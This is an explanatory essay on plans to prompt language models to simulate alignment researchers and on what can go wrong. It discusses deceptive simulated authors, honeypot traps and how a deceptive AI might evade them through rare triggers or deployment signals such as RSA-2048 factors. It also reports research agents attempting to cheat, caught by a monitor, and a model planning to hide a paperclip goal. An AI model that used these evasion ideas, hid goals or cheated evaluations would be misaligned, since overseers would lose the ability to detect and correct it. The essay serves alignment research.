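# Conditioning language models to simulate alignment researchers, and what can go wrong

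## The 2022 proposal and the view of language models behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers in the field have long considered handing part of their work to AI. A 2022 version of this idea relies on little more than a language model's ability to predict text. A user gives the model the opening of a paper by an outstanding alignment researcher, perhaps one who works years from now, and the model predicts the rest, which would itself be alignment research if the prediction were good enough.

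Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, came up with the strategy. Jozdien analysed it in July 2022 in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, written as part of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Institute. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger directly guided the work, and Janus had also mentored Jozdien at a separate programme, the AI Safety Camp. The post is a broad survey that clearly separates the different things that could go wrong. Its only experiments are some preliminary prompting of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Jozdien hedges many of its claims.

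### Predicting text, predicting a world

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that at each position it gives high probability to the token that really comes next. The model thereby assigns a probability to any whole text:

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

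A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. A model with only this training is called a base model.

A prompt fixes the first part of the text, and the model supplies probabilities for what follows. Prompting is therefore conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory. Jozdien's reading goes a step further. Text comes from a world, and a prompt is evidence about which world it came from. If w stands for a possible world behind the text, an ideal predictor behaves as though it weighted each world by

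p(w | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | w) · p(w)

and then continued the text as those worlds would continue it. The term p(w) is the prior, meaning how likely the model rates each world before it has any prompt. No real model carries out this sum explicitly. The formula describes what very accurate prediction would amount to.

Jozdien's example is a prompt that reports an asteroid about to hit the Earth and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the strike. The training data contain no such broadcast. A powerful model would have to account for how society changes between now and the impact, and for practical matters such as when communications would fail before the strike, which determines when the last broadcast goes out.

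Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a much longer treatment of the same approach, find it implausible that a large model would imitate only the broadcaster. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a language model that represented the author but not the surroundings would predict badly. They do expect it to represent things in less detail the further they are from the author.

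Janus's simulator framing treats the model as a simulator and the people, characters and processes whose text it predicts as simulacra. *Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper on how to individuate minds in language models, describes the simulator view as one on which the same model might produce a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) states the underlying assumption that a model trained to predict text will, if training optimizes it strongly enough, simulate the causal processes that created the text. This is a hypothesis about the limit of training, not a finding about any particular model.

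The distinction between simulator and simulacrum matters because their aims can differ. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a story's hero, who would be better off without enemies. But stories usually have enemies, so an accurate predictor includes them, and nothing in its training favours the hero's goals over the villain's.

### Likelihood, not optimality

Jozdien argues that this approach should be safer than other kinds of powerful AI because conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they meet some goal. The example is based on a standard thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer, an AI that converts everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal is to make them. A generative model asked for a lot of paperclips would instead simulate someone going to the store to buy a lot of paperclips.

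Suppose, for illustration, that a shopping trip occurs in one possible world in a thousand and a paperclip-maximizing machine in one in a billion, and that both fit the prompt equally well. The model is then a million times more likely to describe the shopping trip. The machine's world contains vastly more paperclips, but that doesn't affect the model's output, whereas an optimizer searching for the action that yields the most paperclips would choose based only on the number of paperclips.

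A second reason for hope is that a base model never sees the consequences of its own output during training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes pretraining as having no feedback loop from action to input, so the model has no incentive to represent what its outputs do. Hubinger and colleagues similarly assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not sacrifice accuracy on early predictions to make later ones easier. A purely predictive model of this kind would not turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions.

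It might, however, predict an agent that would, and most of the plan's problems start with that possibility. The bias toward ordinary worlds protects the user only while ordinary worlds satisfy the condition, and it doesn't ensure that the author the model predicts is benign. Hubinger and colleagues argue by analogy that nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, even though the person isn't superintelligent.

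### What a prompt can and cannot establish

Hubinger and colleagues compare the model's training data to the output of a camera. The camera is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and developers then scrape and filter that text. The model predicts what the camera will show. A prompt serves as something the camera has already shown, and the model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced it.

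Conditioning on an event also lets a model infer what happened before it. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. This makes conditioning attractive for research. A user could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for the write-up dated a year later. To predict the write-up well, the model would have to work out what happened during that year.

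But the backward inference is limited by the model's knowledge, so the same prompt can lead two models to predict very different worlds. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that observes Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about Hubinger might infer that Hubinger wants to go home to family, while one that knows Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

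They call this an observation conditional, which is a condition on what someone would see or read rather than on what is true. Their example comes from earlier work on reading out a model's internal knowledge. A user can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. The equivalent for the research plan is a prompt that introduces a paper as the one that solved alignment and won the field's highest honours. The prompt can establish that people praise the paper, but not that the paper is correct. A correct proof satisfies the condition, but so does a persuasive error that nobody has caught, or a passage from a novel.

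A better prompt can give the model stronger evidence of a text's source, but not proof. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to condition on an article appearing at the New York Times' own web address rather than on the words "New York Times", which anyone can type. But the address is also only an observation, and someone could fake it.

A commenter under Jozdien's post raised a related complaint. The commenter objected that "simulating a world" suggests the user sets a fact inside the model's picture of reality, when the user only types a sentence such as "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher". The commenter also asked whether two prompts that look alike might produce radically different advice. Jozdien replied that the post is mostly about a theoretical limit, in which prompts that seem similar to people would give similar results if they actually describe similar worlds, and that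 in Jozdien's experience language models become less sensitive to phrasing as they grow. This is a fair answer about fragility, but it doesn't address the gap between praise and correctness, because even a perfect predictor would have only the text to go on.

Conditioning need not mean prompting. Developers can also fine-tune, which means training the model further on chosen examples or on a reward. Suppose they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward r(x), and add a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model π. The ideal result of that training is

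π′(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In theory, then, fine-tuning yields another conditioned predictor, and it can impose conditions that are hard to write as an opening passage, such as that a text never turns violent. Whether fine-tuning behaves this way in practice became an important question.

### The plan and its four sub-problems

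At the limit of capability, Jozdien would ask a model for the work of a superhuman alignment researcher. Jozdien argues that a model could produce this work because the training data contain the information needed to construct an alignment researcher, and the task is to extract it. Jozdien leaves the choice of prompts open and thinks the method could speed up alignment research or, at the extreme, solve alignment outright.

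Less ambitious uses require much less of the model. A developer could fine-tune a model on alignment writing and have it criticise proposals or expand a rough draft into a full post. A developer could also ask a weak model to play the researcher and pick out any useful ideas from the results. In all of these uses, a person remains the researcher and can discard what is useless. With a simulated superhuman researcher, the reader may be unable to tell what is useless, and the safety of the plan then depends on the prediction itself.

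Jozdien divides the risks into outer and inner alignment, each with two sub-problems. Outer alignment here concerns whether accurate prediction would give safe and useful results. Inner alignment concerns whether training has produced a model that only predicts.

- **Does text reflect the world?** Training rewards prediction of the next token, and the world that text describes may differ from the real one. Jozdien was fairly relaxed about this. Existing models learn from the same kind of text and can do mathematics, and alignment research is probably not different in kind. The post allows that the gap could matter for much stronger models.
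- **Is the prior favourable?** A perfect model of reality is no better than reality. The likeliest worlds that satisfy the prompt might contain honest researchers or deceptive ones, and a sufficiently unlikely prompt might come true in some way the user never intended.
- **Is the model secretly an optimizer?** It might have goals of its own and predict text only as a means to them. Jozdien notes that generative models seem at first glance to lie far from optimizers in the space of possible models, and then concedes that the argument is weak. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful. Because prediction is such a simple objective, they regard it as the easiest inner alignment problem they know of.
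- **How does it handle predictions that affect their own truth?** If investors act on the model's forecasts, a forecast that a stock will rise can make it rise, and so can the opposite forecast make it fall. Accuracy alone does not decide between them.

For Jozdien, success would mean having a guarantee against all four, based on either an argument or a verifiable property of the model's internals. Nobody had such a guarantee in 2022.

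### When the plan would matter, and what happened

Jozdien saw two situations in which the strategy could be critically important. In one, large language models remain so dominant that agents built by reinforcement learning cannot compete, and very powerful predictors solve alignment directly. In the other, language models roughly like those of 2022, or their near successors, can already speed up alignment work noticeably. Jozdien thought this second case less dangerous, because hidden optimizers and capable deceptive characters are less likely in weaker models, but any model useful enough to help would still have some version of these problems.

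The post calls a scenario in which language models dominate unlikely, and the main reason still looks sound. Jozdien saw no clear line between research on language models and research on reinforcement learning. Laboratories could build predictors into agents, or apply reinforcement learning to a strong language model and perhaps get an optimizer directly. Timing was also a problem, because someone might reach general AI by another route before a predictor was good enough to supply a superhuman researcher on request.

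By late 2026, language models had become the dominant form of AI, but the leading ones were no longer pure predictors. Developers use post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, to turn them into assistants and agents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe 2025 as a year in which post-training scaled up substantially. They keep much of the simulator framing. In their model, pretraining teaches a repertoire of characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users mostly interact with. They did not find that this model predicted behaviour less well as post-training grew, but they judge the strict view that fine-tuning is just conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

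One of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a dice problem, tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and the text stopped just before the result. Claude continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability, as a predictor of coin flips should. Claude was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced its prediction of text that wasn't the Assistant's.

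Asvin G. and Lindsey find a related change in how models process their own writing. They measured entropy, the spread of a model's probabilities over the next token, and found it three to four times lower when a post-trained model continued its own text than when it continued text from elsewhere. They also compared responses from five models to the same prompts, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did not show this gap between its post-trained sibling's text and the others'. In OLMo-3, an open model with checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning later widened it. Jozdien's worry about reinforcement learning was therefore, if anything, too narrow. Asvin G. and Lindsey read the results as a shift from simulating a character toward acting as one. That reading is reasonable, but a predictor that has seen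 a great deal of one character could also have low entropy.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude agents that did alignment research by searching the literature, proposing a method, training a model with it, testing the result and repeating the cycle. They worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. On deception the agents averaged 85%, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers, who could not revise their proposals after seeing results. This differs from asking a model for the text of a great researcher's paper, because the agents' methods had to work on tests the agents had never seen, whereas a predicted paper comes with no evidence beyond its own text.

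The loop of experiments doesn't make the researcher trustworthy either. A monitoring model found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating. Benchmark gains can also fail to carry over to other settings. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance a stronger model loses when a weaker one supervises it, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the gain disappeared in production.

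Even so, the situation Jozdien thought more likely, in which language models change the pace of research, appears to have arrived for AI research generally. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News's account of the analysis, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure measures the overall pace of development. Outsiders can less easily judge how much of the gain came from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

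## Asking for the world's best alignment researcher

The most direct way to carry out the plan is to describe the researcher and have the model predict what that person would write. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, examined a prompt of this kind shortly before Jozdien's post appeared. The prompt begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher", adds that Alice would like to help humans align AI, and introduces an interview in which a human researcher asks her questions. Jermyn assumes a very good model, one that goes on predicting accurately whatever the prompt contains. Suppose Alice then scores well on a benchmark of alignment tasks. At least three different authors could have written her answers:

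- Aligned Alice is an extremely capable researcher who really does want to help.
- Deceptive Alice is a paperclip maximizer that plays along until it can take over.
- Confused Alice is an overconfident human who believes the opening line and happened to do well on the benchmark.

Deceptive Alice is a malign simulacrum, meaning a simulated author with harmful aims whose text may mislead readers. To simulate her, the model only has to assign a high probability to her having written the text so far.

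### What proof of skill rules out

Jermyn deals with Confused Alice by giving Alice a track record. One version of the prompt includes 132 theorems with her full proofs. Few overconfident amateurs could have produced them, so the model should shift toward authors with real mathematical ability. This helps to the extent that mathematical ability correlates with skill at alignment research. But the user has to supply the proofs, so this version can't show Alice doing anything that people haven't already done.

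In another version, Alice has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed the solutions. The user no longer needs to know the proofs, but has only a report that they were checked. Jermyn points out that an Alice who had already taken over the world could have manipulated the checkers and the researchers. Jermyn therefore proposes opening the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them outside the simulation. This should work well for pure mathematics, but it works less well for alignment, because a theorem about an AI system can be valid and still rest on assumptions that no real system satisfies.

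Neither record helps much against Deceptive Alice, who can also do mathematics. Suppose the model initially gives Confused Alice a probability of 90%, Aligned Alice 9% and Deceptive Alice 1%, and that Confused Alice would produce the record one time in a thousand, while the other two certainly would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Confused Alice falls to about 1%, while that of Aligned Alice rises to about 89% and that of Deceptive Alice to about 10%. The odds of Aligned Alice over Deceptive Alice are still nine to one. The user can expect much better answers, but the probability that Deceptive Alice wrote them is ten times what it was.

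### Giving a deceptive Alice a reason to reveal herself

Jermyn tries to tell the two experts apart by looking for a situation where they would behave differently. The prompt describes a world where a powerful AI can gain a great deal by revealing itself, but would seriously harm people by doing so. Deceptive Alice should take the opportunity and Aligned Alice should decline it. The user then asks the model what people in that world observe afterwards. If Alice has taken over, she was misaligned. Security researchers call this kind of trap a honeypot.

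A careful Deceptive Alice might decide never to accept such offers, since people could be using them to find AIs like her. Jermyn replies that she can't turn down every chance to gain by harming humans, because an AI that did would be safe in practice. So she must be turning down only the offers that look staged, and Jermyn suggests making the offer more plausible. In the first version, all of humanity surrenders to the AI, and in the next, only the leaders of one desperate country do. The last includes only a statement that harmful but profitable opportunities exist. The model fills in whatever the prompt omits with the most likely details, so a vaguer prompt gives Alice less to be suspicious of.

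The trap has a limit that Jermyn calls unavoidable. Alice could commit to defecting only in ways people would never notice, such as nudging human culture toward making paperclips over a million years so that every step looks like a free choice. She could also wait for a rare trigger, such as a particular news event or a date whose hash ends in a certain string. The user could simulate her for a very long time and hope to hit the trigger, but Jermyn sees no general solution without very good tools for reading a model's internals. Jermyn suspects that the stranger an Alice's plan is, the less likely she is to occur. That seems reasonable for arbitrary triggers, but it is less reassuring about patience, which is an ordinary part of any competent deception.

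A commenter on the post added that even looking for subtle defection is risky, because the investigator has to read a lot of text written by a skilled manipulator. The model can also draw a different author on each run, so one Alice declining the bait doesn't show that the next one would.

### Characters who care about the outside world

Jermyn's traps assume that Alice wants something inside the simulated world. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien considers a character who cares about the real world, much as a person who suspects that our universe is a simulation might care about whatever lies outside it. Such a character could behave perfectly in every simulated situation and still be misaligned. The misalignment might not affect the text until the user asks for something that matters in the real world, such as a solution to alignment or a design for an AI.

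To do this, the character has to know when its words will reach real people. Jozdien suggests it could look for a fact that is easy to check but very hard to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. The number is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the primes can confirm them with one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond known methods on ordinary computers. A language model inventing a world could write that someone had factored the number, but it couldn't write the correct factors. A character that waits for the correct factors would therefore pass every simulated test. If the model keeps learning from new text after release, the real factors might one day reach it.

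RSA-2048 still has no publicly known factors. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far is much smaller, at 896 bits. Weis factored it in September with the AI model Claude and published its two 135-digit prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for conventional computers. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence that anyone had. Factors stop being useful as such a signal once they are published. Any model trained on Weis's page could now put the correct factors of RSA-896 into a story, so a character who sees them can no longer conclude that it has reached the real world.

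Jozdien considers adding to the prompt that some character knows the factors, which a person in the story could easily believe. But a character who is fooled by this may have poor judgement about other things too, including alignment. RSA-2048 is also only one of many possible checks, and nobody could write a special prompt for each.

When a commenter raised the same number, Jermyn didn't count it as a case of Alice detecting a simulation. On this view, she defects only under a condition that the test never meets, like the date in the earlier example. Another commenter suggested that a more abstract model might predict what Alice would do on seeing the factors without producing them. This would restore the test only if the model extended its abstractions to new situations in ways people would approve of, and the commenter thought that would require solving several alignment problems first.

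A commenter under Jozdien's post doubted that characters would discover their situation by noticing inconsistencies. Because the model writes both the character and the world, it would have to detect a contradiction before it could predict that a character spots it, and a continuation in which the world makes sense would then be more likely. Jozdien agreed that it would be odd for a character to find out this way, but suggested that an improbable condition might produce a world so unusual that its inhabitants have good reason to think it simulated, or that some quirk of training might leave traces they could detect. The commenter's argument is a strong reason to doubt that characters will notice inconsistencies, but it doesn't apply to a character who concludes from consistent evidence that it is probably in a simulation. The commenter also still worried about characters who, for strategic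 reasons, act as though they were simulated, cooperating until some distant date in the hope that someone will build them in the real world.

As a defence, Jozdien suggests describing Alice as highly sceptical that she lives in a simulation, or putting interpretability tools inside the story so that her colleagues can examine her. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal computations represent. Each added condition can take the predicted world further from the familiar ones that made prediction seem safe.

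### Whether a character is answering at all

So far we have assumed that the model only predicts what an author would write, though that author may be dishonest. Jozdien's inner alignment worry is that the model may secretly be an optimizer with its own goals. In that case, the prompt gives no protection. Even if a user described Aligned Alice perfectly, the optimizer would write as her only for as long as that served its goals.

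Jozdien offers three safeguards and finds serious weaknesses in each. Developers could start training a large model from the parameters of a smaller one that they assume is harmless, such as GPT-3, hoping that the larger model stays close to it. This may limit the larger model's abilities if models of different sizes work in different ways. It also achieves little if training produces much the same model regardless of the starting parameters.

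Developers could also require a property they can verify in the model's workings. Jozdien first considers myopia, which means the model has no concern for later predictions. Ideally, the requirement would leave a margin, so that a brief violation doesn't immediately make the model dangerous. Jozdien's counterexample is a model that picks up the goal of writing "bananas" early on, while the training text happens to reward it. The model meets the requirement because it is myopic and predicts well. If it stops being myopic before the text changes, it could immediately recognize that deception would protect its goal.

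A stronger requirement would rule out optimization altogether. Jozdien raises the concern that a model that became an agent for only a few training steps might plant a deceptive character with its own goal in its picture of the world, which later prompts could call up. In reply to a commenter, Jozdien was not very worried about this, because the model would have very little time to do it and later training might erase the result. The larger obstacle is that nobody knew how to train a model not to be an agent.

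Hubinger and colleagues explain their greater optimism in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*. Once a model has the picture of the world that good prediction requires, the goal of predicting text takes very little extra information to specify, whereas the goal of satisfying human preferences takes a great deal. Deception has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated, because a model with a simple goal of its own can work out what its trainers want and supply it. If the intended goal is about as simple as any rival, that advantage mostly disappears.

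A predictor also has to represent which stream of data it is predicting and how that stream extends to new circumstances, such as when no people are left to collect the text. A deceptive model might need less of this extra information because it can work out whatever answer best serves its goal, but it also needs a way to tell how well it is achieving that goal. Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends mainly on whether the data stream or this way of judging success is simpler to represent, and they suggest collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible.

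They add that deception requires a model to understand its own situation, and pretraining gives it little reason to do so. A commenter objected that developers filter their data more and more heavily, so knowing about the filtering should help a model predict which data remains. The reply was that the incentive exists but is weaker than in reinforcement learning. A harder problem comes from the research plan itself. Researchers would ask the model about people and worlds that don't exist, so nobody can compare most of its predictions with what really happened.

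Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still yields a predictor under a particular condition, which they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They describe two ways it could fail. A model trained to be helpful may begin by predicting a helpful person, and further training may then remove everything from that prediction except the machinery for pursuing goals. Alternatively, the condition may be so complicated that training more easily finds a deceptive agent with a simple goal. Prompting avoids this second problem because the user supplies the condition, so the model needn't store it. As a partial remedy, they propose mixing ordinary text prediction into RLHF training or penalising drift from the original model.

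### Agency outside the persona

By 2026 researchers could study systems that had been through a great deal of such training. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training refines a character called the Assistant, explains several puzzling results. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but this does not happen if the same training examples explicitly request insecure code. This would be expected if training leads the model to infer what sort of character would write the answer, since a character who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is following instructions.

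Another of their examples resembles Jermyn's Deceptive Alice. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude went on to say that the goal was making paperclips and planned how to hide it. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal. It more likely came from stories about dangerous AI. If so, a few words can be enough to elicit a malign simulacrum from a current model.

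Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour of these systems. In what they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to a character. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, is the opposite extreme, in which the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. They place a router between these extremes, a fairly simple mechanism that training might create to choose which character speaks. The conversation's implicit author might also be planning a story in which a sincerely helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt.

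They illustrate the router with a model that can simulate two people. One, whom they also call Alice, knows about events up to 2025, and the other, Bob, knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled even though Bob is telling the truth and Alice never speaks. Jermyn's traps would miss this because they test whether a character is honest, and neither character is lying.

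The evidence doesn't settle whether the network has goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it simulates. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model might. This is evidence against the network having strong, constant goals of its own. But in their coin-flip experiment, the model favoured the Assistant's preferred task, which a pure predictor should not have done. They note that the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other text, in which case every goal would still belong to a character. They think much more post-training will create more opportunity for agency outside any persona, and they are unsure whether their persona-based account will remain as useful as it has been.

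### Judging the answer

Even if the model only predicts and Alice is honest, someone still has to decide whether her paper is right. John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, expects this to be the main bottleneck. He compares the user to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some of them in green ink. A client who doesn't know what is possible can't ask for the right thing or tell a real expert from an incompetent person who sounds confident. Likewise, a user who lacks that knowledge can't reliably tell Aligned Alice from Confused Alice when choosing which researcher to simulate.

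The difficulty remains even if the model is honest. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. Interpretability tools confirm that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, not trying to deceive anyone. A manager concludes that the answer is trustworthy, although it has nothing to do with the plan. The mistake goes uncorrected because nobody notices it. Wentworth advises becoming more expert in alignment, since even partial understanding helps.

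A later commenter thought this uncharitable, because checking an idea is generally easier than having it. Otherwise, the commenter argued, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone. This is a good reply to the claim that outsourcing can't work at all. It is weaker in Alice's case, because finding a flaw that a capable author has deliberately hidden is harder than recognising a good argument.

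Josh Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, proposes grading an AI more on how it investigates a question than on whether the grader likes its conclusion. Developers would score how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, using questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They could also withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovers the main results. Clymer hopes that good habits of inquiry will carry over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. He says this fails if the AI is egregiously misaligned, for instance if it is faking good behaviour. Deceptive Alice would do very well in such training. Critics in the comments added that the more likely failure is subtly flawed work that is hard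 to distinguish from good work, and that an AI might be able to tell original research from work its graders know how to check.

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Readers who can't fully assess a colleague's paper rely partly on knowing that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have much less evidence of this kind about an AI. One way to get such evidence would be to train an AI to imitate a particular top researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, so closely that people trust it to act like Bob where they can't check its output. Whether this can work is an open question, but people can investigate it by experiment. Bob has an advantage over Alice because the AI's work can be compared with his existing papers, whereas Alice has none.

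How much the process matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment work, where experiments can expose mistakes, as in biology or physics. Anthropic's alignment agents of August 2026 had even clearer feedback because they worked toward benchmark scores. Conceptual work, such as a new theory of agency or an overall argument that a system is safe, can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at that rather weak.

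If the AI may be scheming, meaning that it is deliberately working to gain power, evidence about how it produced its work becomes unreliable, and the checks on its output have to be much stronger. Carlsmith would use such an AI only as a temporary measure, and is more hopeful about getting empirical work from it than conceptual work. He favours automating empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work, whereas someone who prompts a model for the world's best alignment researcher is asking for both at once.

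## Asking for a textbook from the far future

A user can ask for the work of many ordinary people over a very long time instead of relying on one brilliant researcher like Alice. *Conditioning Generative Models* also contains a prompt of this kind, in which Jermyn describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, computers run only software that has passed inspection, and humanity spends 2% of GDP on alignment. These arrangements last until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work. Over the next century, machine checkers verify the proofs and outside researchers confirm the contents. The prompt ends by introducing the text of the book, which the model then generates.

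The ban is meant to keep powerful AI out of the predicted world, so that people write the textbook. The 2,000 years allow time for research in which each result depends on the one before. Jermyn would sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers in the real world, which should catch honest mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that checking proofs is enough to protect against a deceptive author, because nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people want from a powerful AI. They assume that reading what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal.

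Jermyn soon proposed a milder request, which asks the model for a future version of the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, from five years ahead. This doesn't require a strange history, and a user who finds five years too risky can ask for fewer. The user can also condition on researchers spending more time on the most important problems, or ask what the researchers later wish they had worked on instead. But five years may be far too short if alignment needs a long chain of results that each depend on earlier ones.

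### Why an improbable world points to a hidden AI

Two thousand years of worldwide agreement is a more unusual thing to predict than five more years of a web forum, and a good predictor has to assign probabilities to the different ways it could have come about. People may really have cooperated (a natural world), or an AI may have secretly taken over and staged the cooperation (a manipulated world).

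An AI might fake a thousand years of alignment research to gain influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. It can expect people in those worlds to ask predictive models for alignment research. If it arranges its own world to fit their prompts, the models will predict text that it wrote, and people may build an AI from its instructions. Faking the research would take very little of its resources.

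This scenario comes from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a September 2022 post whose author worked under Hubinger's mentorship, and the post attaches a calculation to it. Let n be the probability that the model gives to a natural world before any condition, and c the probability that the condition arises naturally. The post assumes that a manipulative AI knows what people will ask for and always arranges it. The condition can then come true in a natural world, with probability nc, or in a manipulated one, with probability 1 − n. Bayes' rule gives the natural world's share of the total:

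P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose the model is 99% confident that the world is natural. The middle column below shows how that confidence changes as the condition becomes less likely. In the right-hand column, the manipulator is imperfect rather than perfect, and meets the condition only 1% of the time.

| Natural chance of the condition (c) | P(natural), manipulator always meets it | P(natural), manipulator meets it 1% of the time |
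|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A commenter on Jermyn's post had already made the argument informally, and Jermyn asked why an AI staging odd events should be more likely than humans happening to do something odd. The formula shows that the manipulated world can start out much less likely and still end up more likely, because the condition eliminates most natural worlds and none of the manipulated ones. Nobody knows c for the textbook prompt, but a global ban lasting 2,000 years is surely far less likely than one in a thousand.

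Even so, predicting a plan's success can be more likely to yield a solution than carrying the plan out. If a plan has a 1% chance of solving alignment and n is 0.99, conditioning on its success and copying the solution works about half the time, because conditioning discards the natural worlds where the plan failed. By the formula, prediction is the better choice whenever c, the plan's chance of success, is below 2 − 1/n. That covers nearly every plan at n = 0.99, only plans with less than a one-in-three chance at n = 0.6, and none at n = 0.5. The comparison assumes that the real world is natural and that every natural world meeting the condition contains a usable solution. The second assumption is optimistic, since a prompt can establish only that people praised the solution.

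### What a manipulator can foresee

In a comment on the September post, Jermyn noticed how much depends on the manipulator's certainty of success. If it meets the condition with probability m, the formula becomes

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)m)

When m and c are both 0.01, the result is 0.99, the same as the prior. A condition is evidence of manipulation only if a manipulator is more likely than nature to produce it.

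A prompt is therefore not risky just because it describes something improbable. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days over several months is extremely unlikely, yet ordinary weather always produces some such sequence, and a manipulator has no special reason to pick the one in the prompt. Jermyn suggested exploiting this by specifying plausible weather that shifts voter turnout in key districts, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. Jermyn conceded that the pattern might still look suspicious enough for the model to predict an AI that controls the weather.

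Jermyn also proposed drawing the condition at random from ten equally useful ones, so that a manipulator could guess it at most one time in ten. The post's author replied with an example of four useful events, no two of which can occur together, each with a natural chance of one in eight. If the user picks one at random, a manipulator guesses it one time in four, so the odds shift toward manipulation by a factor of two. If the user instead conditions on any one of the four happening, the natural chance is one half and the manipulator always succeeds. The shift is again a factor of two, so random choice gains nothing over the vaguer condition. Jermyn concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose, though the author wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomising.

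In the textbook prompt, details such as the transistor limit do little harm if no manipulator could guess them. The celebrated solution to alignment is the dangerous detail, because a manipulator would expect people to ask for it.

### Making the request less dangerous

A shorter horizon leaves less time for someone in the predicted world to build a malign AI, but it helps only if the user also asks for less than a complete solution. A complete solution to alignment by next year is much harder to explain naturally than one within fifty years, so shortening the horizon makes that condition less likely.

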